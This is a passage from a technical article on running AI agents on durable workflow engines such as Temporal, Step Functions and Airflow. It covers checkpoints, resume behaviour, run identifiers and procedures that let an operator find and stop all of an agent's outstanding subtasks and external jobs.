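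LangGraph's integration raises an error if the developer hasn't marked a node, so developers can't leave the choice to a default by accident. But the mark doesn't control the size of the node, so a node that makes ten tool calls is still one activity.

OpenAI's hosted tools, such as web search and the code interpreter, run on OpenAI's servers during the model call, so the history has only one activity for the call, however many searches it includes. Work in a sandbox is easier to follow because a pre-release feature makes every command, file read and file write a separate activity.

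Pydantic AI supports all three layouts. When its ready-made coding agent delegates to a copy of itself, the copy's calls become activities in the same workflow. Delegating to a different agent puts that agent's whole run inside one activity. In that case the subagent's model requests don't count toward the parent's usage limits, so a parent limited to 50 requests could have a subagent that makes hundreds. A developer can instead set `child_workflow` on an asynchronous function tool to give the subagent that the tool runs a separate history. For Deep Agents, a separate package, deepagent-temporal, intercepts requests for subagents and starts a child workflow for each, according to its *Sub-Agents as Child Workflows*.

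Temporal's guarantee that a step is recorded before it runs doesn't carry over to DBOS or Prefect. According to Pydantic, both engines run an agent's steps in the workflow's own process, so no server dispatches those steps separately. For Apache Airflow, Pydantic lists the single-task AgentOperator.

Developers can check an integration by running the agent once with every tool and subagent, then comparing the history with what they know the agent did. Anything missing from that test history will also be missing from the history an operator consults when they need to stop the agent.

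### Checkpoints

Many agent frameworks save their own checkpoints so that an agent can survive a crash. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent's state at one moment. LangGraph saves one at each round of steps, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*. If a node fails, the developer can restart from the last successful round, and LangChain says nodes that had already finished in the failed round don't run again.

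A checkpoint contains the results so far, whereas an event history also has an entry for each request still in progress. If the checkout agent's process dies during the restart, the latest checkpoint contains the plan and may name the restart as the next node, but it doesn't list the calls inside that node. Depending on its settings, LangGraph can also start a node before it has finished saving the checkpoint. With checkpoints, some other program has to notice the crash and resume the agent, while Temporal hands the unfinished task to another worker.

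Teams that run LangGraph on Temporal don't need to store LangGraph's checkpoints separately, because replaying Temporal's event history rebuilds them. Temporal recommends a checkpointer that keeps them in memory. In the integration for AWS's Strands Agents, Temporal disables the framework's own snapshots because the event history is the source of truth.

Frameworks also differ in what they do when they resume. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, set out six properties that a developer might expect:

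- the program continues from the last recorded state
- no outside effect happens twice unless someone deliberately starts a new branch
- a new branch uses the new answer that someone gave it
- the framework refuses to save invalid state
- a paused program accepts only one answer
- identical records lead to identical decisions about what to rerun

Khan used a formal model to check that one design can satisfy all six, and found no violation in 7.4 million distinct states. In the main comparison of real frameworks, each test was a fixed sequence of Python calls that paused, crashed or resumed a program and counted how often an outside effect occurred. These tests used no language model.

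| Framework | Notable finding |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated work after a forced kill, although it had recorded that work; ignored the new answer on a new branch; saved invalid state without an error |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Reran completed methods that had outside effects |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Reran the earlier part of a step |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a node |
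| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Rejected altered state with an error, which no other framework did |

No two frameworks behaved alike. CrewAI reran completed work, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex reran the earlier part of a step, which is consistent with its guidance that developers should make that part safe to repeat. A developer who moves a payment agent from one framework to another could introduce double payments without seeing any error.

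Khan also had several processes answer the same pause at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process triggered the effect. If two managers approved a payment at the same moment, it could go out twice. Khan built a fix that records the first answer in the shared database and refuses the rest.

The study doesn't estimate how often these faults occur in practice, and it didn't test a durable engine, though Khan counts replay from recorded results as correct behaviour. Temporal can repeat an activity whose result never reached the server, which could break the rule against repeated effects. But Temporal reruns only activities without a recorded end, whereas LangGraph reran work whose completion was already recorded on disk.

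### Designs that start from the log

Some newer systems make the log the agent's primary record from the start, so developers don't need to add an engine later. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source runtime in which small pieces of code called behaviours react to new events and add their own. The runtime computes the agent's current state from the log.

Each event has a `caused_by` field that identifies the event that triggered it. In Nakajima's example, an agent researches companies for an investor. Event 7 is a request to a model for research questions, and its `caused_by` field points to event 4, which created a record for the company. Event 4 points to event 2, the user's goal. These links are more fine-grained than Temporal's parent fields, which link whole executions.

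ActiveGraph also differs from Temporal in how it replays calls to models, whose output is unpredictable. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each complete request and stores the response under that hash. During replay, a request with the same hash gets the stored response. If a developer has edited the prompt, the hash changes and the runtime by default makes a new call. Temporal instead matches requests by their order in the history.

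The example run covered three companies and produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. It shows that a reader can trace every result to its cause, but it used prerecorded responses, so it doesn't test whether the log would list work still running after a crash. Nakajima doesn't require a request to be written to disk before the call goes out, so a crash could leave a tool call running that the log doesn't list. The paper also leaves open how several machines could write to one log, which a large team of subagents would need.

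Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, uses a similar log. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes three parts: a harness (the program that calls the model), a sandbox where the agent's code runs, and a session that connects them. The session is an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. An earlier design put the harness and sandbox in one container, so a crash in either destroyed the session, according to notes on a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026). *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a replacement harness can now resume from the last recorded event.

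A log with separate entries for calls and results lets an operator look for calls that have no result. This search finds every running call only if the harness logs each call before the sandbox receives it.

### When an engine is worth its cost

Jarmak suggests three questions for deciding whether a workflow needs an engine:

1. Would a crash expose meaningful unfinished work?
2. Does the workflow wait for outside events?
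3. Does it have outside effects that nobody can reverse?

A yes to any of these questions favours an engine. If all the answers are no, a timer, a lock file and a fresh look at the source data are usually enough. An engine would have complicated one of Jarmak's own maintenance jobs without improving it. The job did about 44 seconds of work every two hours and never overlapped with itself in 77 runs.

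The questions concern recovery, but the need to stop an agent is a separate reason to use an engine. An agent that starts test suites on rented machines might lose nothing important in a crash, but its operator would still want a list of those suites so they could stop them. The list matters less for a 44-second job, which would probably finish before anyone could read the list.

Another of Jarmak's projects, which did adopt durable workflows, took 15 commits across 45 files and added 11,662 lines, 4,665 of them tests. The workflow itself was a small part of this, and most of the effort went into stable identifiers, clean data formats, requests that were safe to repeat, tests with deliberate failures, and checks against stored data. One person's system is a poor basis for an estimate, but these figures suggest that a team should plan for much more than the workflow code.

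Some constraints continue after the launch. Activity names become part of stored histories, and Pydantic warns that they "must essentially never change" because a new name can leave running workflows stuck. Inputs and results also take up space, and Temporal limits each item to 2 MB. An image can be only about 1.5 MB, because the integration converts images to text before storing them.

Histories can also contain secrets. The history stores a sandbox command's output as an activity result, and the OpenAI Agents SDK's sandbox client for local development copies the worker's environment variables into each process the agent runs. If an agent printed those variables, the worker's API keys would end up in the history, where anyone with access could read them unless the team had encrypted the history. Temporal advises developers to use a remote sandbox in production.

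### Identifiers for runs and subagents

Every subtask should carry one identifier for the agent run that caused it. Temporal's root field changes when a top-level agent continues as new, and Step Functions and Airflow have no such field, so the developer can create a root run identifier when the agent starts and pass it to every descendant. The identifier can go in a search attribute (a field the server indexes) in Temporal, in the input in Step Functions, and in the run's `conf` in Airflow. Adding it to trace baggage also makes it available to the code that creates spans.

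Predictable names for child workflows are just as useful. In this Python example, the agent builds each name from its own workflow ID, the subagent's role and a counter:

```python
ROOT = SearchAttributeKey.for_keyword("AgentRootRunId")

self.children += 1
await workflow.start_child_workflow(
    Subagent.run,
    SubagentInput(root=inp.root, task="Find slow requests in the logs"),
    id=f"{workflow.info().workflow_id}/read-logs-{self.children}",
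    search_attributes=TypedSearchAttributes(
        [SearchAttributePair(ROOT, inp.root)]
    ),
)
```

If the top-level agent's workflow ID is `checkout-0412`, a subagent two levels down might be `checkout-0412/read-logs-1/search-2`. An operator can read the subagent's ancestry from its ID, even after Temporal has deleted the histories of the workflows in between. Temporal doesn't allow two open executions with the same ID, so an accidental second request to start the same child fails while the first is still open.

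The workflow has to pass the counter's value to the new run at Continue-As-New. If the counter went back to zero, the new run would try to use the name `read-logs-1` again, and the request would fail if Monday's subagent was still using it. The programmer should also choose the role names, since a name made up by the model could clash with another or mislead an operator.

Pydantic AI names a child workflow by adding a random-looking identifier to the parent's workflow ID. These names show ancestry but not the subagent's role. A developer can set a fixed ID for a tool's child workflow, but two simultaneous calls to the tool would then use the same ID, and the second child wouldn't start.

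The same scheme works for the idempotency keys that tools send to outside services. Jarmak explains that a key should identify the piece of work. A new key for each attempt would make a retry look like new work. A key that identified only the user could merge two separate orders. A key such as `checkout-0412/restart-1` avoids both problems, and the tool can also use it to label any job it starts on another system.

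Copies of an agent need the root identifier too. In the demonstration that Temporal built with OpenAI, a user can fork an agent's session, which copies the conversation into a new workflow. Temporal gives that workflow the Abandon policy, so it continues after the original closes. If the fork received only a new root identifier, an operator searching for the original agent's work would miss the fork. The fork should keep the original identifier and add one of its own.

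If the root identifier disagrees with Temporal's parent fields, the operator should trust the parent fields, because the server fills those in.

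## Listing an agent's outstanding subtasks

A program can list an agent's outstanding work by starting at the agent's execution and working down through its subagents. In Temporal, an operator who wants to stop the agent should have the program request a description of each open execution from the server, then search the index once for any executions it missed. Reading the full histories also finds timers but takes many more requests.

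### The procedure

A program that reads histories works like this:

```
to_read     = {the agent's workflow ID}
outstanding = {}
unread      = {}

while to_read is not empty:
    take one workflow ID out of to_read
    for each run in its chain, from the current run back to the first:
        read every page of the run's history
            (if this fails, add the run to unread and continue)
        open = opening events without a closing event
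        if the run has closed:
            drop activities and timers from open
            drop children whose current run has closed
        add open to outstanding
        add the workflow ID of each child in open to to_read
```

The program requests a subagent's current run by workflow ID alone, because the run ID in the parent's history may belong to a run that has since continued as new. It then checks that the server returned the right execution by comparing the run ID in the parent's ChildWorkflowExecutionStarted event with `first_execution_run_id` in the first event of the returned run. If they differ, an unrelated execution has probably reused the workflow ID.

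Closed runs matter when listing outstanding subtasks only because their child workflows may still be running. When a run closes, its timers end and the server stops dispatching its activities, although a worker may still be partway through one. A child workflow can continue if its parent close policy allows it.

### Ten items in four histories

Suppose the checkout agent has two subagents, A and B. A is reading the server logs with help from its own subagent, A2, and B is examining the database. Each has used only one run so far.

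| History | Outstanding items | Total so far | Still to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A, B, restart of the test server, ten-minute timer | 4 | A, B |
| A | A2, two log searches | 7 | B, A2 |
| B | Database query, five-minute timer | 9 | A2 |
| A2 | Model call | 10 | None |

The ten items are three child workflows, five activities and two timers. The agent isn't one of them because it is the root. The agent and the three child workflows are the four open executions in the tree.

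Temporal returns histories in pages, with a token for requesting the next page. The number of requests is therefore:

```
requests = sum over all runs of ⌈events in the run ÷ events per page⌉
```

If the four histories have 1,800, 900, 400 and 100 events, and each page holds 200, the program makes 9 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 17 requests. Most of those pages contain only finished work. Reading a history at Temporal's limit of 51,200 events would take 256 requests, even if the agent had just one activity outstanding.

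The program can read the histories of A and B at the same time, but it can find A2 only by reading A's history. It therefore needs at least one round of requests for each level of the tree, however many requests it makes at once.

Temporal's command-line tool has a ready-made version for people who want to watch an agent:

```
temporal workflow trace --workflow-id checkout-0412 --depth -1
```

Despite its name, this command reads event histories, not OpenTelemetry traces. According to Temporal, a depth of -1 includes child workflows at any level. The display hides the details of some child workflows by default, and `--no-fold` shows them.

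### Describing each execution

Temporal's DescribeWorkflowExecution call returns an execution's pending work without its history. According to Temporal, the response lists activities, child workflows and Nexus operations separately, but it doesn't list timers. Four calls, one for each open execution, therefore return eight of the ten items. Amazon's older Simple Workflow Service includes timers in a similar summary, but AWS's *WorkflowExecutionOpenCounts* lists only how many are open.

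An operator who plans to cancel the whole agent can usually leave timers off the list, since a timer can't outlast its run. But anyone who wants to know when the agent will act next needs them, because a workflow that is waiting until tomorrow morning to send an email may have no pending activities or child workflows today.

For activities, the describe call gives more information than the history. It shows whether a worker has picked up the task, which attempt is in progress and when the last heartbeat arrived, so the operator can tell whether the restart of the test server is running or still queued.

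For each pending child workflow, Temporal returns the workflow ID, run ID, workflow type, parent close policy and the number of the event that requested the child. In the Temporal forum thread *Retrieving a parent workflows children/child executions*, temporal_salmon asked how to find a workflow's children without having kept references to them in the code. The reply recommended this list for children that are still pending.

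The response can also include a pending workflow task, even when the execution has no pending activities or children. This means that the workflow's code is running or about to run, and could start more work. A local activity may also be running inside that task.

### Searching the index

Temporal also maintains a search index of workflow executions, which it calls Visibility. A single query can find the open executions in the agent's tree:

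```
temporal workflow list --query \
  "RootWorkflowId = 'checkout-0412' AND ExecutionStatus = 'Running'"
```

In the example, this returns four rows, one each for the agent, A, B and A2. The rows cover only three of the ten items because a workflow's activities and timers don't have entries of their own. According to Temporal, each row in its Python library also has the parent's and root's identifiers, so a program can rebuild the tree.

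The query works only if the server indexes the root's workflow ID. Current Temporal releases almost certainly index it by default, along with the root's run ID and the parent's workflow and run IDs, but Temporal's *Search Attributes* omitted all four from its list of default fields in July 2026. According to Temporal's *Releases*, version 1.23.0 added `ParentWorkflowId` and `ParentRunId` in 2024, and Temporal's *v1.24.0* (2024) added `RootWorkflowId` and `RootRunId`. Both sets of notes call these system attributes. The notes for version 1.31.0, released in April 2026, mention two new indexed fields but not the removal of any of these four. An operator can check a particular server by searching for a child they already know about.

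Before these fields existed, developers had to add their own. The forum reply to temporal_salmon suggested a custom attribute for the parent's workflow ID. From version 1.23.0 on, workflows can no longer set a custom attribute named `ParentWorkflowId`. As a temporary measure, Temporal offers a setting that makes the server ignore such values instead of failing.

Continue-As-New keeps the workflow ID, so the query finds subagents from both Monday's run and Tuesday's, even though their root run IDs differ. According to Temporal, a subagent's later runs also keep their parent link, as do runs created by a reset. If an earlier, unrelated agent used the same workflow ID, the query will also return its leftover subagents. Searching for the developer's own root run identifier avoids this problem if every subagent has one.

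Teams that build workflow IDs from the parent's ID can search by prefix instead, with `WorkflowId STARTS_WITH 'checkout-0412/'`. The final slash excludes an agent called `checkout-04120`.

#### How far behind the index can be

Temporal updates the index asynchronously. According to Temporal, changes usually appear quickly but can take several seconds or longer, and its cloud service doesn't guarantee a maximum delay, so waiting a fixed time before searching doesn't guarantee complete results.

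A stale index may still list a subagent as running after it has finished, but a describe call on the subagent will show that it has finished. The index may also omit a subagent that has just started, and the search result won't show that anything is missing. The operator can find that subagent by making a describe call on its parent and checking the list of pending children, because Temporal treats the describe call as the authoritative source for a single execution's state.

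The count command can't confirm that a list is complete, because its results are approximate. Temporal aims for its cloud service to answer 99.5% of index queries successfully over 30 days, but it treats an empty result as a success.

In the forum thread *How to get all completed workflows from a parent-workflow in golang*, a developer made a different mistake by searching for closed executions with the parent's ID as the `WorkflowId`, and found no children. That field contains an execution's own ID, so the search could match only runs of the parent. The reply advised against using the index to find children because of the delay, and recommended keeping the reference that the code receives when it starts a child.

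#### What the index adds

The index can find running subagents that the procedure above would miss. Suppose A2 starts a helper with the Abandon policy and then finishes. A's history shows A2 as completed, so the program doesn't read A2's history and misses the helper. The program could read the histories of finished subagents too, but an agent that has run for weeks may have thousands of them. The helper's root field still identifies the agent, so one search of the index finds the helper.

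| | Reading histories | Describing executions | Searching the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items found in the example | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Requests in the example | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| How current the result is | Up to date for each execution when read | Up to date for each execution when read | May be seconds or more behind |
| Shows whether an activity is running or queued | No | Yes | No |
| Finds running children of finished subagents | Only by reading finished subagents' histories too | Not by following open children | Yes, once the index has caught up |

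Describing the four executions and searching the index once takes five requests. If the search returns an execution that the program hasn't seen, the program should describe it and continue down from there. Before dropping an execution from the list, the program should also check that it has closed, because an execution missing from the index may still be open.

None of these methods covers an activity that the agent started directly, without a workflow. Version 1.31.0 of Temporal's self-hosted server disables such activities by default. If a team has enabled them, the operator needs to search for activity executions separately.

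### Equivalent calls in Step Functions and Airflow

The same procedure works in the other two systems with different calls. In the Airflow column, `RUN` again stands for the path of one DAG run.

| Step | Step Functions | Airflow |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether an execution is open | `DescribeExecution` | `GET RUN`, then read `state` |
| List its unfinished work | `GetExecutionHistory`, then look for Entered events without Exited events | `GET RUN/taskInstances` with the unfinished states |
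| Find its children | Read the ARNs returned to StartExecution tasks; for Distributed Maps, `ListMapRuns` and then `ListExecutions` with each `mapRunArn` | `GET RUN/taskInstances/{task_id}/xcomEntries/trigger_run_id` for each triggering task |
| Search more widely | `ListExecutions` for one state machine, with `statusFilter=RUNNING` | `GET /api/v2/dags/~/dagRuns/~/taskInstances` with the unfinished states |

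Step Functions has no call that returns only an execution's pending work, so the program has to read histories. It must also check children whose StartExecution task has finished, because the parent may not have waited for them. If A had started 60 children without waiting for them, the program might make 60 DescribeExecution calls to find one that was still running.

Listing the running executions of the helpers' state machine may be quicker, but ListExecutions can't filter by parent, so the program still has to read each running helper's input for the parent's ID. AWS describes both ListExecutions and DescribeExecution as eventually consistent, so either may omit a recent change. If an execution's status matters, the operator should also check the last event in its history.

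Airflow's API reads the database tables directly, so there is no separate index that could be out of date. As in Step Functions, the program has to look for the children of both successful and unfinished tasks. A DAG run can briefly have no running tasks while the scheduler prepares the next one, so the operator should treat the run as open until its `state` is `success` or `failed`.

### Children without a run, or with a newer one

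When a parent has requested a child that hasn't started yet, the parent's history has a StartChildWorkflowExecutionInitiated event but no ChildWorkflowExecutionStarted event, and the describe call returns an empty run ID for the child. The child belongs on the list because it may start at any moment. If A2 were in this state, the example would have nine items instead of ten, since A2 couldn't yet have made its model call.

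Looking up such a child by workflow ID normally produces a "not found" error. But if another execution already has that ID, the child will fail to start, and until the parent's history records that failure, a lookup returns the other execution. The program should check that the execution's parent fields identify the agent or subagent that made the request. Otherwise the operator might cancel unrelated work.

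Continue-As-New causes a different error. If the program looks up A using the run ID in the agent's history, and A has since continued as new, the server returns a closed run with the status `ContinuedAsNew`. A program that treated every closed run as finished would drop A, its two log searches, A2 and A2's model call, which is half the list. The program should follow the chain of runs to the current one, even if A continues as new while the program is reading the history.

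An agent's outstanding subtasks can include children started by its earlier runs. Temporal's default parent close policy terminates a run's children when the run closes, so a child that keeps running afterward normally has a different policy. Describing only the agent's current run would miss such a child.

### Other namespaces and missing permissions

A search covers only one namespace, according to Temporal's *List Filter*. If an agent used Nexus to order a database copy from a team in another namespace, the search won't return the workflow that makes the copy. The describe call for the agent lists the pending Nexus operation, but not the work in the other namespace. The operator can look for a link to that workflow in the NexusOperationStarted event, then continue the listing there.

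Temporal defines a child workflow as running in its parent's namespace, but it also documents a `namespace` field on the events that record child workflows. The entries for pending children don't have this field. If a lookup returns "not found" for a child that has a run ID, the program should read the namespace from the event before concluding that the child is gone.

The operator may also lack permission to read part of the tree. Step Functions permissions can differ between state machines, so an operator might be able to read the agent, A and A2 but not B. The program would then find eight of the ten items, including B but not its query or timer. The request for B's history returns an error, which is why the pseudocode keeps a list of unread runs. A program that ignored the error would present the eight items as the complete list.

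The gap can be harder to notice in Airflow, because its search across all DAGs leaves out any that the caller can't read and returns no error. The operator can detect the omission by comparing the result with the child run IDs that the triggering tasks stored, if those tasks are readable.

### A tree that grows during the listing

An agent can start new work while the program is still reading event histories. If B starts another subagent just after the program finishes reading B's history, the final list omits that subagent even though no request fails.

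A program can detect this by recording each history's run ID and event count as it reads, then requesting them all again after reading the last history. Temporal includes both in its description of each execution. Histories only grow, so if a run ID and event count are unchanged, the server added no events to that history in between.

If all four histories are unchanged in the second round, the list was correct when the first round ended, because each history was still the same as when the program read it, and no subagent could have started a child without adding an event. In the example, the second round takes four more requests. It doesn't cover children of finished subagents, which still depend on the index, or local activities, which have no events while they run.

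If a history has changed, the program reads the new events, follows any new children and checks again. It can also keep the list current by watching each history for new events. Temporal's `wait_new_event` option holds a request open until the next event arrives or the request times out.

Two listings with the same items are weaker evidence than unchanged histories, because a subagent could start after the program has passed its parent in either listing. A busy agent may add events so often that the second round never succeeds. The operator then has to stop the agent from starting new work before making the final list.

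## Finding work started outside the engine

An operator who lists an agent's outstanding child workflows, activities and timers can still miss work the agent caused. Some of it runs in the engine without a parent link, such as a workflow that an activity started through an ordinary client. Other work runs on systems the engine doesn't control, such as a test suite on a rented machine.

Work started outside the engine usually appears in the agent's history only as a completed activity. If the checkout agent submits a test suite to a cloud service that accepts it within a second, the activity completes while the suite still has six hours to run. The completion event stores whatever the activity returned, so the operator can find the job's identifier there only if the developer wrote the activity to return it.

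| Work the activity started | What its result may contain | Where to look for the work |
|---|---|---|
| **In the engine, without a parent link** | | |
| Workflow started through a client | Workflow ID and run ID | Temporal's search index |
| Schedule | Schedule ID | List of schedules, then a search for their runs |
| Activity without a workflow | Activity ID | List of standalone activities |
| **Beyond the engine** | | |
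| Background process | Process number | The worker's machine |
| Cloud job | Job ID | The provider's job list |
| Cron entry (a command that a machine runs at set times) | Often nothing | The machine's cron table |
| Queued message | Message ID | The queue and its consumers' records |
| Task for a remote agent | Task ID | The remote service |

### Workflows started through a client

In GitHub's *Start orphan child workflow from workflow*, a developer wanted to return a result at once and run a wrap-up workflow the next day. To keep the wrap-up independent, the developer's program called an activity that started it through a client. The thread includes the first events of two executions, one started by a client and the other as a child:

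| Field | Started by a client | Started as a child |
|---|---|---|
| `parentWorkflowExecution` | Null | The parent's workflow ID and run ID |
| `parentInitiatedEventId` | 0 | 5 |
| `identity` | `87986@sytd` | Empty |

The `identity` value looks like a process number and a machine name. For a workflow started from an activity, it would normally point to the worker. This narrows the search but may not identify the agent, since one worker can serve many agents. The root field doesn't help, because Temporal treats a workflow without a parent as its own root. A search for the agent's descendants misses such a workflow.

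According to an answer in the forum thread *Behavior for Nested workflow started without ChildWorkflowOptions*, the end of one workflow doesn't affect the other, and the first workflow's history doesn't record the second one's completion. Another forum user, Sean, noted that cancelling or terminating the first workflow wouldn't cancel or terminate the second.

The simplest remedy is often a child workflow with the Abandon policy, which can outlive its parent and still has the parent fields. In *How to start an entity (i.e., long running, non-child) workflow*, kminder objected that such children count towards the parent's limit and made the code harder to test. A developer who starts the workflow from a client instead should set the agent's root run identifier as a search attribute in the same request. If the server keeps its index in an SQL database, each custom attribute belongs to one namespace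 and must be defined again in any other namespace where the agent starts workflows.

### Schedules

A schedule starts workflows at set times, for example to check the checkout page every 30 minutes. Temporal's *Schedule* says that a schedule has its own ID and is independent of any workflow execution. Between runs, there may be no ordinary workflow to find. Temporal implements each schedule as a workflow internally, but servers that use Elasticsearch hide these workflows from normal views.

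The operator therefore has to look for both the schedule and the executions it has started. Temporal's *Schedules* warns that the list of schedules may omit one that the agent has just created. The executions are easier to find, because each has the schedule's ID in a search attribute. If the developer starts every schedule ID with the agent's workflow ID, one query finds all the running ones:

```
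temporal workflow list --query \
  "TemporalScheduledById STARTS_WITH 'checkout-0412/' AND ExecutionStatus = 'Running'"
```

Pausing or deleting a schedule doesn't stop executions that are already running. Temporal also deletes schedules automatically some time after their last planned run, so work they started may still be running even when the schedule list is empty.

Shutting down the Temporal server only postpones its scheduled runs. When the server returns, it can start runs that came due during the outage, by default up to a year late. An operator who restarts an old server should check its schedules before starting any workers.

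Temporal's older cron jobs leave a clearer record because their timing is a property of the workflow execution. They appear in an ordinary workflow search.

### Activities without a workflow

Temporal made standalone activities generally available in September 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). They suit single jobs such as sending an email, and an agent's tool could easily use one. Temporal's *Standalone Activity* explains that the server stores each job before any worker receives it, as it does for activities in a workflow. But a standalone activity has no event history and no workflow that owns it.

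On a self-hosted installation, these activities need server version 1.32.0 or later. The operator can list those that haven't finished with a separate command:

```
temporal activity list --query "ExecutionStatus='Running'"
```

The status "Running" includes jobs that no worker has picked up. In Temporal's example, a file-processing job has had this status for a week, but its detailed description shows that it is still on its first attempt and in the state "Scheduled".

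Standalone activities accept custom search attributes, so developers can use one to record the agent's root run identifier on them too. They also have a separate ID space from workflows, so `checkout-0412` could identify both a workflow and an unrelated activity. A program that merges the workflow and activity lists should store the type with each ID.

### Background processes

A tool that runs a shell command may leave a process running after it returns. Coding agents have their own task lists for such processes, but these lists can be wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three command-line coding agents list and stop background tasks. A script replaced the model and issued each product's own tool calls, five times per product. The researchers then checked which processes remained in the container.

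| Product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | The stop tool reported success and removed the task from the list, but the process kept running |
| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | The product stopped the right task by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | The product listed background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its identifiers referred to a wrapper shell |

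For each product, all five runs gave the same result. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for how often that result occurs extends down to 57%. The findings apply only to the versions tested. Operators should check the machine itself, because an empty task list may only mean that the product has lost its record of the task.

In the Claude Code test, the surviving process became a child of `init`, the root of the Linux process tree, so a program that followed parent process IDs could no longer trace it to the agent. A Linux control group, or cgroup, avoids this problem because a process's descendants join its group automatically and stay there after their parent exits.

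*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cgroup this way. Its launcher keeps tracking a task's processes after the main one exits, and cleans up the task's settings only when the group is empty. *ContractWarden* also avoids relying on process numbers, because Linux reuses them and a number stored in last week's history could now belong to an unrelated program.

A developer can run each tool call in its own cgroup, named after the activity, and let the activity complete only when the group is empty. The activity would then stay outstanding while a background test suite is still running. This method misses a container started through a separate container service, because the container isn't a descendant of the tool's process, so the operator also has to query that service.

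### Recording a launch before making it

For cloud jobs and other outside work, the developer can arrange for the history to list the job before it exists and until it ends:

1. The workflow code chooses an identifier, such as `checkout-0412-tests-1`, and passes it to an activity as input.
2. Temporal stores the input in ActivityTaskScheduled, then dispatches the activity.
3. The activity launches the job under that identifier and adds the agent's root run identifier as a tag.
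4. The activity, or a child workflow that watches the job, stays open until the job ends.

The workflow code has to choose the job's identifier. If the activity generated it, the identifier would reach the history only when the activity finished, and a retry would generate another. If later agents may reuse the workflow ID, the job's identifier should include the agent's first run ID too, or the service might return an earlier agent's job.

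In Python, the activity could look like this, where `jobs` is a small wrapper around the cloud service:

```python
@activity.defn
async def run_tests(job_id: str) -> str:
    job = await jobs.create_or_get(job_id)
    while not job.finished:
        activity.heartbeat(job_id)
        await asyncio.sleep(10)
        job = await jobs.get(job_id)
    return job.result
```

The function `create_or_get` launches the job, or returns the existing one if the service already has a job with that identifier.

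#### Two crashes

| When the worker dies | Agent's history | Cloud service | What the retry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Temporal records the activity, before the launch | Activity outstanding | No job | Launches the job |
| After the launch, before the worker reports the result | Activity outstanding | One job, running or finished | Finds the job and waits for it |

In both cases Temporal detects the missing heartbeats and gives the activity to another worker. The histories look the same, so an operator who checks before the retry has to look up the identifier in the cloud service. If the service has no such job, the retry may still launch it, so the operator can't conclude that none will run until the activity has closed and no worker is still running an old attempt.

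Without an identifier chosen in advance, the second crash would lead to a duplicate test suite, and the history would eventually contain only the duplicate's ID.

This can happen even if the worker doesn't crash. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* warns that a request can time out and leave the caller unsure whether it succeeded. A fix posted on GitHub for the Python library of BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, addresses a similar case. It makes the library look for an existing job after a failed request, since the job may have started anyway.

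#### What cloud services accept as an identifier

Amazon's container service, ECS, accepts a client token, which is a unique, case-sensitive string. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency*, repeating a successful launch with the same token and settings returns the original result, but reusing the token with different settings produces an error. If the developer doesn't supply a token, AWS's library generates one for each call, so a new activity attempt would get a different token.

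The token applies to one cluster, so a retry sent to another cluster could start a second copy of the job. Services may also discard tokens after a while, so after a long outage the activity should search for the job by tag before launching it again.

BigQuery lets the caller choose the job ID, and Google's Go library relies on this to make retries safe. A second run needs a new ID, because reusing a failed query's ID would return the same failed job, as Google explains for its Python library. The activity should therefore reuse the ID when it retries a launch. If the job itself failed and the agent reruns it, the workflow code should choose the next ID, `checkout-0412-tests-2`, and pass it to a new activity.

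#### Waiting for the job to end

Temporal's *Polling External Services* recommends a loop with heartbeats, like the one above, when the program needs to check every second or so. For checks a minute or more apart, it suggests an activity that checks once and fails if the job isn't ready. Temporal then retries the activity at a fixed interval, so a six-hour job checked 360 times would still have one outstanding activity and no extra events.

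Temporal advises against writing the loop in workflow code with timers. Each pass would add about 11 events: three for the activity, two for the timer and six for the workflow tasks that follow them. The same 360 checks would add nearly 4,000 events.

If the cloud service can call back when a job ends, polling is unnecessary. Temporal's *Delayed Callback (Webhooks)* describes an activity that submits a job and saves a task token. The activity's function returns, but Temporal keeps the activity open until a program reports the result with that token. If the callback is lost, the history shows the finished job as outstanding until the activity times out.

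An activity's timeout ends Temporal's wait without ending the job. If the activity has an eight-hour limit and the test suite takes ten, the history will show a timeout while the suite runs for another two hours. The developer should set a shorter limit on the job itself.

#### Cron entries, messages and remote agents

A cron entry has no end to wait for, so replacing it with a Temporal schedule is better. *Temporal Schedules*, a design guide, suggests wrapping the existing script in a workflow with a single activity, which gives each run a history. If the script isn't safe to repeat, the developer should turn off retries.

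A message has to stay in the queue until the engine has a record of it. Temporal describes a program that receives messages from Google's Pub/Sub service, runs a standalone activity for each one, and acknowledges the message only after the activity returns. If the program crashes before acknowledging a message, the message is still in the queue.

Pub/Sub may then deliver the message again. Using the message's ID as the activity ID prevents two copies from running at once, but by default Temporal allows a second activity with the same ID once the first has closed. To prevent that, the developer has to choose the Reject Duplicate policy, which works only until the retention period ends. The message should also include the agent's root run identifier so that the receiving program can add it to the activity.

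A remote agent can be handled like a cloud job if its service accepts an identifier from the caller and reports when the task ends. The open activity then represents the whole task. Any subtasks are in the remote service's records, and the operator can list them only if the service makes those records available.

### Reconciling the history with other lists

Some launches will bypass this procedure, perhaps because a tool is old or a developer made a mistake. Reconciliation finds them by comparing the job identifiers in the histories with an independent list of what is running.

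Suppose the checkout agent's histories contain six job identifiers, four in open activities and two in closed ones. The cloud provider lists five running jobs with the agent's tag:

| Activity | Cloud job | Number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Running | 3 | The procedure is working |
| Open | Not listed | 1 | The job hasn't started, has just finished, or isn't in the list yet |
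| Closed | Running | 1 | The activity timed out or returned too early |
| Closed | Not listed | 1 | The job has finished |
| None | Running | 1 | A tool launched the job without recording it |

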